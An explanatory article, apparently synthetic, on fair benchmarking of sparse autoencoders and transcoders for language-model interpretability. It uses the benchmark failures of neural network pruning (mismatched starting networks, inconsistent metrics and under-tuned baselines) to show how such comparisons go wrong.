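# How to compare sparse autoencoders and transcoders fairly: lessons from the benchmark failures of neural network pruning

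## Pruned networks, sparse dictionaries and the curve both are judged by

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are sparse dictionary methods, used to study the inside of a language model. At every layer, the model represents each token, a small piece of text, as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. Individual entries are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. A sparse dictionary method rebuilds the vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction will stand for something a person can recognise, such as female names or punctuation marks. Since 2023 they have proposed many of these methods, usually promoting a new one by showing that it rebuilds activations more accurately than earlier methods with the same number of directions.

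Researchers in neural network pruning, an older field, promoted their methods with much the same kind of evidence. Pruning shrinks a trained network by deleting weights, the numbers set during training, and a pruning paper typically reports how much accuracy remains at a given size. In *What Is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) gathered the results of 81 such papers to find out which technique was best, and concluded that the published results were not enough to tell. People comparing sparse dictionary methods today can learn from how this happened, to the extent that the two fields are alike.

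### Pruning

Researchers have pruned networks since the late 1980s. Interest grew sharply in the 2010s, when the most accurate networks began to need more memory and computation than a phone could easily provide. A network can be written as a function $f(x; W)$ of an input $x$ and weights $W$. Pruning turns it into $f(x; M \odot W')$, where $M$ is a mask of ones and zeros, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $W'$ is the set of weights after any retraining. A zero in the mask removes a weight for every input.

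Nearly all the methods that Blalock and colleagues surveyed derive from one procedure. It starts by training a network until it stops improving. The next steps are to score every weight, delete the weights with the lowest scores, and train the remainder a little further to recover lost accuracy, which is called fine-tuning. Many methods repeat the scoring, deleting and fine-tuning several times. The simplest score is a weight's absolute value, and this "magnitude pruning" has been competitive with more complex methods. Some methods delete single weights and others whole neurons or filters. Some rank weights within each layer and others across the whole network. Schedules for deleting and fine-tuning also differ widely.

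The compression ratio is the original size divided by the new size, so deleting three quarters of the weights gives a ratio of 4. Light pruning often leaves accuracy unchanged and can even raise it, but heavy pruning lowers it. We can therefore learn little about a pruning method from a single pruned network, and need networks at different compression ratios to characterise it. A method's trade-off curve plots accuracy at several of these ratios, each of which is called an operating point.

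### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs an activation vector from itself by way of a much longer vector that is mostly zeros. Its standard form, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues set it out in *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for these methods, has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

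Here $x$ is the activation vector and $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction. The ReLU function replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, which is either active (above zero) or zero on a given token. The number of latents is the dictionary width. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction, scaled by that latent's value. Widths are large. For example, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

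Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the values of the latents, which discourages having many of them active. A higher coefficient $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The decoder's directions also need a constraint, usually a fixed length of one. Without it, training could shrink every latent and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower the penalty and change nothing else.

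Wide dictionaries also suffer from dead latents, which no longer activate on any input. In practice, a latent counts as dead if it doesn't activate on any of about ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They reduced the share to 7% in their largest SAE with a better initialisation and an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

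### Transcoders

Each layer of a language model contains an MLP block, a small network that transforms every token's vector separately. A transcoder takes the input of such a block and predicts its output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used the same encoder and decoder as a ReLU SAE and changed only the target in the loss, from $x$ to $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$:

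$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x)-\hat{y}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

Because their targets differ, an SAE describes a state of the model, while a transcoder describes a step of its computation and can replace the block. The motivation for transcoders was circuit analysis, which traces how one latent influences another. Between transcoders in two layers, the direct influence of an earlier latent on a later one is the earlier latent's value times a fixed number determined by the weights alone, so part of the explanation holds for every input.

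Two extensions have become common. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, proposed the skip transcoder, which adds a dense linear path $W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,x$ to the output so that the latents need not account for the part of the block's behaviour that is simply linear. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built circuits from a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer $\ell$ is then a sum over the latents $z^{\ell'}$ of every layer up to it,

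$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}$$

and the reconstruction error is a sum over all layers. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP block of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of a set of test prompts.

| Method | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | an activation vector | the same vector |
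| Transcoder | the input of one MLP block | the output of that block |
| Skip transcoder | the input of one MLP block | the output of that block, with a linear path to help |
| Cross-layer transcoder | the MLP inputs of all layers | the MLP outputs of all layers, each from latents at that layer and earlier ones |

### Ways of keeping latents sparse

Competing methods often differ in the rule that decides which latents are active. The original rule, ReLU with an L1 penalty, has a known defect called shrinkage, which makes latent values too small. For example, if one latent must reconstruct an activation of size 1, with penalty weight $\lambda = 1$, a latent value of $z$ gives a loss of $(1-z)^2 + z$. This loss is smallest at $z = 1/2$, so training settles on half the correct value, even though $z = 1$ would reconstruct the activation perfectly.

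*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) avoided it with the Gated SAE. One part of this SAE's encoder determines whether a latent is active, another determines how large it is, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first. The JumpReLU SAE from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets the latent to zero below it, and penalises the number of active latents directly. TopK, which Gao and colleagues brought to language models, has no such penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and zeroes the rest. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) loosened that rule by keeping the $n \times k$ largest latents over a batch of $n$ tokens, so that some tokens get more than $k$ and others fewer. After training, BatchTopK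 uses a fixed threshold instead.

The Matryoshka SAE changes the loss instead. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) nests several dictionaries inside one another and requires each to reconstruct the input on its own, from the first few latents up to the full width. The early latents have to cover general concepts because the smallest dictionary has no other latents to represent them.

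Most of these rules carry over to transcoders. Paulo and colleagues trained theirs with TopK, for example, and Ameisen and colleagues used JumpReLU.

### Reading the trade-off curve

Sparsity has a standard measure, L0, the average number of latents active per token. Lower means sparser. Fidelity has several measures, and the most direct is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). With $y$ for the target, $\hat{y}$ for its reconstruction and $\bar{y}$ for the average target,

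$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-\hat{y}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-\bar{y}\rVert_2^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0%, and a dictionary that always returned the average target would have an FVU of 100%. If a dictionary has 30, 50, 20 and 60 active latents on four tokens, its L0 is the average, 40. If its squared errors on those tokens are 1, 3, 2 and 4, and the squared distances of the targets from their average are 10, 15, 10 and 15, its FVU is the ratio of the two sums, 10/50, or 20%.

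A second measure, loss recovered, shows how the error affects the language model's predictions. It is $1 - (H^* - H)/(H_0 - H)$, where $H$ is the prediction loss of the intact model, $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place of the original activation, and $H_0$ is the loss with zeros instead. If $H = 3.0$, $H^* = 3.2$ and $H_0 = 11.0$, loss recovered is 97.5%. Some papers report only the increase from $H$ to $H^*$.

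To draw a curve, researchers fix the width, train several dictionaries with different values of $\lambda$ or $k$, and plot the fidelity of each against its L0. Every point costs a separate training run. Here are invented FVU values for two methods at four operating points:

| L0 | Older method | Newer method |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 27% |
| 40 | 22% | 20% |
| 80 | 16% | 15% |
| 160 | 12% | 13% |

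One method is a Pareto improvement on another if, over a stated range of operating points, it is at least as good on both axes and better on one. The newer method meets that condition from L0 20 to 80 because it has lower FVU at equal sparsity. At 160 the order reverses, so an unqualified claim of Pareto improvement would be false, and a comparison that stopped at 80 would miss the reversal. Some pairs of points can't be ranked. The newer method at L0 40 is sparser than the older one at 80 but less faithful, and the table doesn't show which is preferable. A gap between curves can also be read horizontally, by comparing sparsity at similar fidelity. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reported that Gated SAEs need half as many active latents as the ReLU baseline for comparable fidelity.

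### What the pruning audit found

Blalock and colleagues collected 79 pruning papers published since 2010 and two classics, from 1990 and 1993, that recent work still used for comparison. They started with widely cited papers and the papers citing them, searched a year of proceedings from five large conferences, and then added any pruning paper that one already in the collection used as a comparison. Barring oversights, this last step left no such paper out, so the central finding is hard to dismiss as a gap in the sample.

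More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, another quarter compared it with exactly one, and nearly all compared it with three or fewer. Dozens of methods, many from peer-reviewed papers, never appeared as a comparison in any later study. Some researchers had unknowingly reinvented techniques from the 1980s, including magnitude pruning.

The papers can't be compared afterwards by their reported numbers, because the 81 papers used 49 datasets and 132 network architectures, in 195 combinations. The most common combination, the VGG-16 network on the ImageNet collection of photographs, appeared in only 22 papers. Three of the six most common used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits so easy that simple models classify over 99% of it correctly. Blalock and colleagues found that only 37 papers had a result on any of the four most common combinations outside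 MNIST. Inconsistent metrics, different starting networks, sparsely sampled curves and unreported variation between random seeds spoiled many of the remaining comparisons.

Results across the corpus still consistently showed that networks can lose many of their weights with little or no loss of accuracy, and that at heavy compression many methods beat deleting weights at random. But nobody could use those results to rank the methods or estimate how much the field had progressed in thirty years.

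Pruning papers from 2026 suggest that comparison practices have changed unevenly. *SPRUNN* (2026) compares its method with more than 30 earlier ones, more than any paper in the audit's corpus did. But *A Hierarchical Importance-Guided Multi-objective Evolutionary Framework for Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2026) notes that baseline performance is missing for some competing methods. It also notes that its two results tables list different numbers of competitors because earlier papers did not all use the same datasets and network depths.

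### How far the analogy goes

Pruning and sparse dictionary papers both present their evidence as a trade-off curve between two quantities. In both fields, a setting moves a method along the curve, and many papers claim to have shifted the curve itself. Karvonen and colleagues observe that the sparsity–fidelity trade-off is typically the main evaluation in papers on new SAE designs. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still plots it, for SAEs on Qwen3-1.7B at L0 80 and 160. Some claims are sweeping, such as the statement in *AdaptiveK* (2025) that its method "transcends traditional Pareto Frontier".

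Gains are often small in both fields. Pruning methods frequently changed accuracy by much less than one percentage point, so even a minor difference in set-up could decide which looked better. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new rule for spreading active latents over the layers of a cross-layer transcoder, which lowers FVU from 27.64% to 27.07% at the same total of 360 active latents. That average combines gains of 1.3 to 1.6 points in the hardest middle layers with losses in the last nine. A difference of half a point may well be real, but readers need to know the noise level to judge one that small. Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that even the most reliable SAEBench quality metric struggles to separate variants of one architecture.

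Missing comparisons are less of a problem for sparse autoencoders than they were for pruning. The papers that introduced the Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK variants all compared their variant with at least one earlier method, and the later papers used two or more. The pruning failures most likely to recur are the subtler ones, in which methods are compared unfairly.

The most important difference between the two curves is what the vertical axis measures. For a pruned network it is accuracy, which measures how well the network classifies images or does some other job. Pruning's weak axis was the horizontal one, since the number of weights is only a loose guide to speed or memory use. For a sparse dictionary the vertical axis is fidelity, but a reconstructed activation isn't useful in itself, because the original is already available. Fidelity and sparsity are both proxies for how well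 the latents help people understand the model. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could give every possible activation its own direction, which would make it perfectly sparse and faithful but explain nothing. Karvonen and colleagues accordingly call the curve "necessary but not sufficient".

A dictionary can be better despite a slightly worse reconstruction score at the same sparsity. At an L0 of 40, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues' Matryoshka SAEs leave slightly more variance unexplained than competing SAEs, but they far less often show a defect in which a latent for female names, for example, doesn't activate on "Lily" because a narrower latent has taken over that case. Optimizing for sparsity encourages this defect because it leaves one latent active instead of two. Transcoders can also misrepresent the computation itself.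 *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model with a known mechanism, where the transcoder matches the model's behaviour but represents a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this. In pruning papers, higher accuracy did not raise quite this concern.

The horizontal axes also differ. Pruning removes weights once, for all inputs, whereas a dictionary keeps all its latents and limits how many are active at a time. That number can vary a great deal. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda's BatchTopK SAE activated a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others, and a single average L0 doesn't show this variation. A plot of FVU against L0 also leaves out width, the total number of latents in the dictionary. A wider dictionary can reach a lower error with the same number active because it has more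 directions to choose from, which is why Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare reconstruction error between dictionaries of different widths.

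## Fixing the model, the data, the dictionary and the metrics

Two trade-off curves can be compared fairly only if the methods used the same model and data, had comparable resources, and were scored with the same formulas. Pruning papers often violated these conditions, and the violations were easy to miss because papers that named the same network and dataset could still differ in the details.

### The starting network

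A pruning method's results depend on which trained network it starts from. Blalock and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet-56, a standard image classifier, at different learning rates to produce Weights A and Weights B. They applied magnitude pruning to both, ranking weights either within each layer (layerwise) or across the whole network (global). The two methods gave similar accuracy on Weights A, but global pruning was more accurate on Weights B at high compression.

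Nearly every pruning paper tried to correct for the starting network by reporting the change in accuracy, but that correction fails here. By that measure, layerwise pruning from Weights B appears to beat global pruning from Weights A, although layerwise pruning never beats global pruning when both start from the same weights. Some networks lose less accuracy than others under identical pruning, and subtracting the initial accuracy doesn't remove that difference. If one team had published the layerwise result and another the global one, even a careful reader comparing the two papers would have picked the wrong method.

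Published papers started from different networks. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, cite two papers from the same period that pruned VGG-16 on ImageNet. One started from a network with 88.44% top-five accuracy (how often the right label is among the network's top five guesses), and the other from one with 89.9%. The architecture could be unclear too. Blalock and colleagues point out that "ResNet-50" refers to two different designs, and that many papers used "VGG-16" for custom versions with layers removed or shrunk. One 2017 paper carefully described a network with an 800-unit layer that isn't in the network's public definition.

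### One name, several quantities

Pruning papers also used the same words for different measurements. Deleting three quarters of a network's weights gives a compression ratio of 4 by the usual definition. Many pruning papers instead used the term for the fraction of the original size removed, which gives 0.75, and they seldom printed the formula. A column headed "Pruned%" gave the share of weights removed in some papers and the share remaining in others.

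Papers disagreed even on how many operations an unpruned network needs. Blalock and colleagues found three papers that reported 371, 724 and 1,500 million operations for running AlexNet, an early image classifier. A speedup calculated within one paper may still be valid if the paper counted operations the same way for both networks, but one calculated across papers will not be. For example, a pruned AlexNet that needs 300 million operations has a speedup of 1.2, 2.4 or 5 times, depending on which of the three figures is used for the original.

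Even with exact definitions, researchers must choose which quantity to compare. Blalock and colleagues found that on ResNet-18, global pruning was more accurate than layerwise pruning when the pruned networks were the same size, but less accurate when they had the same theoretical speedup (the original number of multiply-adds divided by the new number). Networks with the same number of weights can differ in speed because a weight requires more computation in a layer that processes larger images. The reversal implies that global pruning left the slower network at a given size. The better method therefore depends on whether someone wants a small file or a fast program, and Blalock and colleagues recommend always reporting both measures.

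### A ladder of comparison setups

Wang and colleagues proposed that two pruning methods should share whatever is needed to ensure that any advantage comes from the pruning itself, and not from the training before it or the fine-tuning after it. They sorted the comparisons in the literature by strictness. In their list, an epoch is one pass through the training data, and a schedule sets the learning rate at each epoch.

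| Setup | What the compared methods share |
|---|---|
| S1 | Dataset, network architecture, and compression or speedup |
| S2 | S1, plus the same trained starting network |
| S3.1 | S2, plus the number of fine-tuning epochs |
| S3.2 | S2, plus the whole fine-tuning schedule |
| S4.1 | S3.2, plus the number of epochs spent on pruning |
| S4.2 | S3.2, plus the whole schedule used during pruning |
| SX-A | Total epochs of initial training, pruning and fine-tuning |
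| SX-B | Total computation of initial training, pruning and fine-tuning |

Early papers used S1, partly because every team had to train its own starting network. Public collections of trained networks later made S2 practical, and it was still the most common setup in 2023. Wang and colleagues consider S2 too weak because it ignores fine-tuning schedules, which strongly affect the result, and they recommend S3.1 or stricter. The usual obstacle is the extra work, since S3.2 requires researchers to rerun competing methods, sometimes without usable code.

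SX-A and SX-B come from a dispute over whether pruning a large network is better than training a small one from scratch. Wang and colleagues tested this with ResNet-34 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and found that the answer depended on the setup. At their highest pruning ratio, 95%, the small network trained from scratch reached 76.7% accuracy. The best pruned network reached 77.6% under S4.2, 79.6% under SX-A and 75.8% under SX-B. SX-B puts pruning at a disadvantage because an epoch on the large network takes about twelve times as much compute as one on the small network. To keep total compute equal, the large network could train for only two or three epochs before pruning, instead of thirty.

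Wang and colleagues don't say which total is right, because the large network's training matters only to someone who has to train it. Anyone who can download the network may reasonably leave its training out. A comparison therefore has to state what its total includes.

### The same activations and the same text

Likewise, a lower FVU for a sparse dictionary should come from the proposed sparsity rule, loss or architecture. A similar ladder lists the other possible causes.

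| Level | What the compared methods share | Otherwise, a gap may come from |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | Language model, layer, and exact activation with its preprocessing | Activations that are easier to reconstruct |
| D2 | D1, plus training tokens and evaluation tokens | More training, or easier text |
| D3-width | D2, plus dictionary width | More directions to choose from |
| D3-parameters | D2, plus the number of trained parameters | More adjustable numbers per latent |
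| D3-compute | D2, plus training compute | More computation per training step |

D2 builds on D1, but the three D3 levels are alternatives. Methods that match on one of them often differ on another.

Matching the language model is easy because everyone can download the same weights, but matching the layer takes more care. *AdaptiveK* and *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) both report results for Pythia-160M, a small language model. However, *AdaptiveK* runs its benchmark evaluations at layer 3 and *Aligned Training* uses layer 8, so their scores can't be compared directly.

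Dividing the error by the variance doesn't solve this, just as reporting changes in accuracy didn't solve it for pruning. T5-small has an encoder that processes the input text and a decoder that generates the output. *AdaptiveK*'s method explained 97% of the variance at layer 3 of the encoder, but only 74% at layer 3 of the decoder.

The better method can also change from layer to layer. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) measured how few connections between the latents of two SAEs are enough to preserve a model's predictions. Jacobian SAEs, whose training penalises such connections, scored 24.5% better than TopK SAEs at one layer of a toy language model and 14% worse at another. Both methods therefore need testing at the same layers, preferably several.

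SAEBench offers a common standard for the evaluation text. Karvonen and colleagues use 128-token sequences from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with 3,200 sequences for loss recovered and 32,000 for sparsity. They leave out the special tokens that mark the beginning, end and padding of a text, because some existing SAEs never trained on them. Including or excluding such tokens can change the measured error a lot. If a beginning-of-text token had an activation vector ten times as long as those of other tokens, the same relative error on it would add a hundred times as much to the total squared error. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives the dataset, sequence length, both counts and the excluded tokens in a few lines, which is enough for a reader to check that the settings match.

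Training data needs the same care. For its trade-off curves, *AdaptiveK* trained its own method and seven baselines on the same 250,000 activations, each taken from the last token of a text. But on the benchmark for feature absorption, in which a narrow latent takes over some of a general latent's cases, it compared its SAEs with published SAEBench dictionaries trained on 500 million tokens, 2,000 times as many. *AdaptiveK* reports that its SAEs showed less absorption and calls this especially impressive given the smaller training set.

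But less training isn't necessarily a handicap on the absorption measure, because longer optimisation for sparsity may produce more absorption. Last tokens may also behave differently from tokens in general. The comparison can't separate the effects of the method from those of the data. The data is also hard to reproduce exactly, because *AdaptiveK* gives the length of its texts as 1,024 tokens in one place and 2,048 in another.

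### Width, parameters and compute

The Gated SAE shows how much can depend on the choice among the D3 levels. Its training loss runs the decoder twice, which makes a training step up to 50% more expensive than for a ReLU SAE of the same width. It needs hardly any extra parameters, because the two parts of its encoder share most of their weights. The sharing scheme adds just two numbers per latent. Take a Gated SAE with 100,000 latents, trained on activation vectors with 1,000 entries. The fair ReLU baseline then depends on what we hold equal:

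| Held equal | Latents in the Gated SAE | Latents in the ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Parameters | 100,000 | about 100,100 |
| Training compute | 100,000 | 150,000 |

*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, is the conference version of the paper that introduced Gated SAEs. It compares them with baseline SAEs at equal compute, which is the hardest test for the Gated SAE because it gives the baseline the most latents. The baselines had 50% more latents, but the Gated SAEs still had better fidelity at equal sparsity at every site tested. The paper also notes that the gap is larger at equal width. A comparison that matched only width would have reported this larger gap, even though part of it came from the Gated SAE's additional computation.

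Compute can mean several things. Rajamanoharan and colleagues observe that training time usually rises by much less than 50%, because most of it goes to producing activations with the language model or reading them from disk. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) measured a 21.3% increase in the time of a training step from an additional loss term, excluding the time taken by the language model. Total training time would increase by a smaller percentage. A baseline can also use its additional compute to train on more tokens instead of adding latents, which keeps the widths equal but means the amount of training data no longer matches. Researchers should report what their compute figure includes and how the baseline used the additional compute.

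Comparing methods at equal parameter counts favours those that share weights. Fillingham and colleagues introduced the Staircase SAE, a set of SAEs for successive layers in which each reuses all the latents of the earlier ones and adds a block of its own. In a four-layer model with five SAEs, the first has one block of latents and the last has five. Because they share weights, the five together have only about 1.5% more parameters than five separate SAEs of one block each. At equal parameter counts, the Staircase SAEs therefore have up to five times as many latents per layer. Separate SAEs with the same widths as the Staircase SAEs would need three times the parameters in total. Comparing at equal width instead favours methods with many parameters per latent, such as the cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent has a separate decoder direction for every layer it writes to.

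Correcting a metric for size can also change which method wins. Fillingham and colleagues rank the connections between two SAEs by importance, keep fewer and fewer of them, and measure how much the model's predictions change. Their absolute score is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better. Their relative score is that area divided by the number of possible connections. Across whole transformer blocks of the toy model, Staircase SAEs were 29% worse than TopK SAEs on the absolute score but 63% better on the relative score.

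The difference in widths explains this reversal. At the last block, the two Staircase SAEs have four and five blocks of latents, so there are 20 times as many possible connections between them as between two TopK SAEs of one block each. The Staircase pair's absolute score there was worse, at about 2.3 times the TopK pair's. Dividing that ratio by 20 makes the Staircase pair's relative score 89% lower. Fillingham and colleagues acknowledge that inactive latents can inflate the relative score and that the absolute score can favour small, densely connected dictionaries. They report both scores in the paper, but the abstract gives only the relative improvement for Staircase SAEs.

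### Formulas for explained variance

Explained variance is usually one minus FVU, and Brzozowski and Chung calculate it that way. *AdaptiveK* defines the "Fraction of Variance Explained" as

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x-\hat{x})}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

This ratio is the unexplained fraction, since it is 0 when the reconstruction is perfect. The paper also says that its plots show one minus this ratio, labelled as unexplained variance, with lower values better. But by the printed formula, one minus the ratio would be the explained fraction, and higher values would be better. The mistake is probably only in the text. Elsewhere the paper treats higher explained variance as better, and in a table for two additional models, BERT and T5-small, the highest value, 0.97, belongs to the reconstruction with the highest cosine similarity. Still, anyone who implemented the printed definition would get the scores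 backwards.

The two formulas differ even after we correct the label, because variance ignores a constant offset that squared error counts. Suppose two activations are the numbers 1 and 3, and a dictionary reconstructs them as 2 and 4. Both errors are −1, so their variance is zero and the variance formula gives 100% explained. Brzozowski and Chung's formula gives 0%, because the squared errors and the squared distances from the average activation both add up to 2. The decoder's bias should learn to remove most constant offsets, so the gap will usually be much smaller, but even a small gap can matter when methods differ by half a point.

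The denominator varies too. Deshpande's training loss divides the squared error by the squared length of the activations, while FVU divides it by their variance. On raw activations, the two could differ greatly. For activations of 9 and 11 with a total squared error of 0.4, the FVU is 20%, but dividing by squared length gives 0.2%. Deshpande subtracts a fixed average from the activations first, which makes the two measures nearly equal.

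### The reference point in loss recovered

Loss recovered is measured relative to a useless reconstruction. Most papers use zero ablation for this reference, which replaces the activation with zeros. Brzozowski and Chung arrange the formula differently, as does *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), but both versions are algebraically equivalent to the standard one. *ProtSAE* (2025), which applies SAEs to models of proteins, writes the ablation as a separate function. This makes it clear that another reference could be used, such as mean ablation, which substitutes the average activation.

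The choice can change scores considerably. In the earlier example, the intact model had a loss of 3.0 and zero ablation raised it to 11.0. Suppose mean ablation raises it to 5.0.

| Reconstruction | Model's loss | Loss recovered, zero reference | Loss recovered, mean reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A | 3.2 | 97.5% | 90% |
| Dictionary B | 3.1 | 98.75% | 95% |
| Always the average activation | 5.0 | 75% | 0% |

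Dictionary B is better under either reference. But if one paper tested A with zero ablation and another tested B with mean ablation, readers would see 97.5% for A and 95% for B, and prefer A. Zero ablation also makes the gap between A and B look four times smaller, because it damages the model so badly that any reasonable reconstruction scores close to 100%.

In this example, a dictionary that learned only the average would recover 75% of the loss but explain 0% of the variance. Brzozowski and Chung use the average as the reference for explained variance and zero as the reference for loss recovered, so equal percentages on the two metrics don't represent equal quality.

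The word "zero" can also mislead. One of Deshpande's controls sets the normalised activation to zero before converting it back to the original scale. Because the normalisation had subtracted the mean, this amounts to mean ablation, and Deshpande labels it correctly. Someone who read only the line of code might call it zero ablation. It is safest to print the three losses so that readers can calculate the score and check the reference.

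### Equal scores, different information

Two dictionaries can match on every level of the ladder, have the same L0 and the same squared error, and still preserve different information. Deshpande proves this for linear readouts. A readout is a weighted sum of an activation's entries, fitted to predict some property of the token. Deshpande fits it by ridge regression, which penalises large weights with strength $\lambda$. If the rows of $X$ are the activations of $n$ tokens and $y$ lists the property's value for each token, the fitted predictions are $K_X\,y$, with

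$$K_X = X\,(X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top$$

A reconstruction $\hat{X}$ preserves the property well if a readout fitted to $\hat{X}$ makes nearly the same predictions as one fitted to $X$, which means the distortion $\lVert K_X\,y - K_{\hat{X}}\,y\rVert^2$ is small.

The proof needs only two tokens with two-entry activations. One numerical case is

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat{X}_1=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat{X}_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

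Both reconstructions use one active latent per token and have a squared error of 0.25. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a diagonal entry $t$ gives a prediction of $t^2/(t^2+1)$, which is 0.5 for an entry of 1 and about 0.69 for an entry of 1.5. Suppose the property is "this is the first token", so the correct value is 1 for the first token and 0 for the second. For the first token, the readouts from the original activations and from $\hat{X}_2$ both predict 0.5, but the readout from $\hat{X}_1$ predicts 0.69, a distortion of 0.037. For the property "this is the second token", $\hat{X}_2$ has this distortion and $\hat{X}_1$ has none. A similar pair exists for every positive $\lambda$.

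Neither reconstruction in this example has really lost anything, because both would allow nearly perfect predictions with almost no penalty on the weights. In a worse case, two properties might be equally common and account for equal shares of the variance, each along its own direction. A dictionary that omits the first property can have the same L0 and FVU as a dictionary that omits the second, but a researcher looking for the first property would find it only in the second dictionary.

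Deshpande also tested whether trained dictionaries can differ in this way, by adding a penalty on readout distortion to the usual loss. The test used three pairs of BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small. The two SAEs in each pair had the same initial weights, training token order and width (16,384), but only one was trained with the penalty. The penalty lowered average distortion by 10.6% to 11.4%, while changing squared error by less than a third of a percent and L0 by less than one latent. The SAEs trained with the penalty were clearly better for 67% to 69% of randomly chosen targets and clearly worse for 9% to 10%.

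The evidence comes from a single layer of one small model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. But even in these closely matched pairs, the better SAE depended on the task. With the new SAEs' reconstructions in place, GPT-2's predictions on web text were slightly closer to the intact model's than with the ordinary SAEs, but its accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on sentences where it had to choose between two names.

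## Tuning the baseline as hard as the new method

A comparison of two methods on the same model, dataset and dictionary width can still be unfair if one method's settings were tuned more carefully than the other's. Researchers may spend weeks tuning their own method but take the baseline's settings from an old paper. In pruning, this made simple methods look much worse than they were.

### An old pruning method with a higher learning rate

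L1-norm pruning dates from 2017 and is one of the simplest ways to shrink an image classifier. It adds up the absolute values of the weights in each filter (a group of weights that responds to one visual pattern), deletes the filters with the lowest totals, and retrains what remains. The original recipe for ImageNet was 20 epochs of retraining at a fixed learning rate of 0.001. Wang and colleagues retrained for 90 epochs instead, starting at 0.01 and lowering the rate in steps. Here is their result for ResNet-50 beside some of the published results they collected:

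| Method | Year | Retraining epochs | Accuracy | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAL-0.5 | 2019 | 30 | 71.95% | 1.76 |
| Taylor pruning | 2019 | about 25 | 74.50% | 1.82 |
| DCP | 2018 | 60 | 74.95% | 2.25 |
| CCP-AC | 2019 | 100 | 75.32% | 2.18 |
| GReg-1 | 2021 | 90 | 75.16% | 2.31 |
| GReg-2 | 2021 | 90 | 75.36% | 2.31 |
| L1-norm, new recipe | 2017 | 90 | 75.24% | 2.31 |

With the new recipe, L1-norm pruning matches or beats most of its successors. The most informative rows are the two GReg methods, which used the same learning rates and number of epochs as that recipe. One is 0.08 points worse than L1-norm pruning and the other is 0.12 points better. We can't conclude much about GAL from its much larger gap, because it had a third of the retraining.

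Wang and colleagues attribute the poor original recipe to a common belief that a pruned network has already converged, so it needs only brief retraining, at a learning rate low enough to preserve what it has learned. They argue that heavy pruning makes the network harder to train, so it needs more retraining or a higher rate. To test this, they trained ResNet-34 on 100 ImageNet classes, pruned 95% of the filters in the targeted layers, and retrained at two different rates. They then repeated the lower-rate retraining with more epochs.

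| Epochs before and after pruning | Higher rate | Lower rate | Lower rate with extra epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 90 | 79.57% (0.1) | 77.64% (0.01) | 79.59% (60 extra) |
| 60 and 60 | 77.81% (0.01) | 70.53% (0.001) | 77.33% (180 extra) |
| 90 and 30 | 75.20% (0.01) | 29.89% (0.0001) | 78.18% (1,485 extra) |

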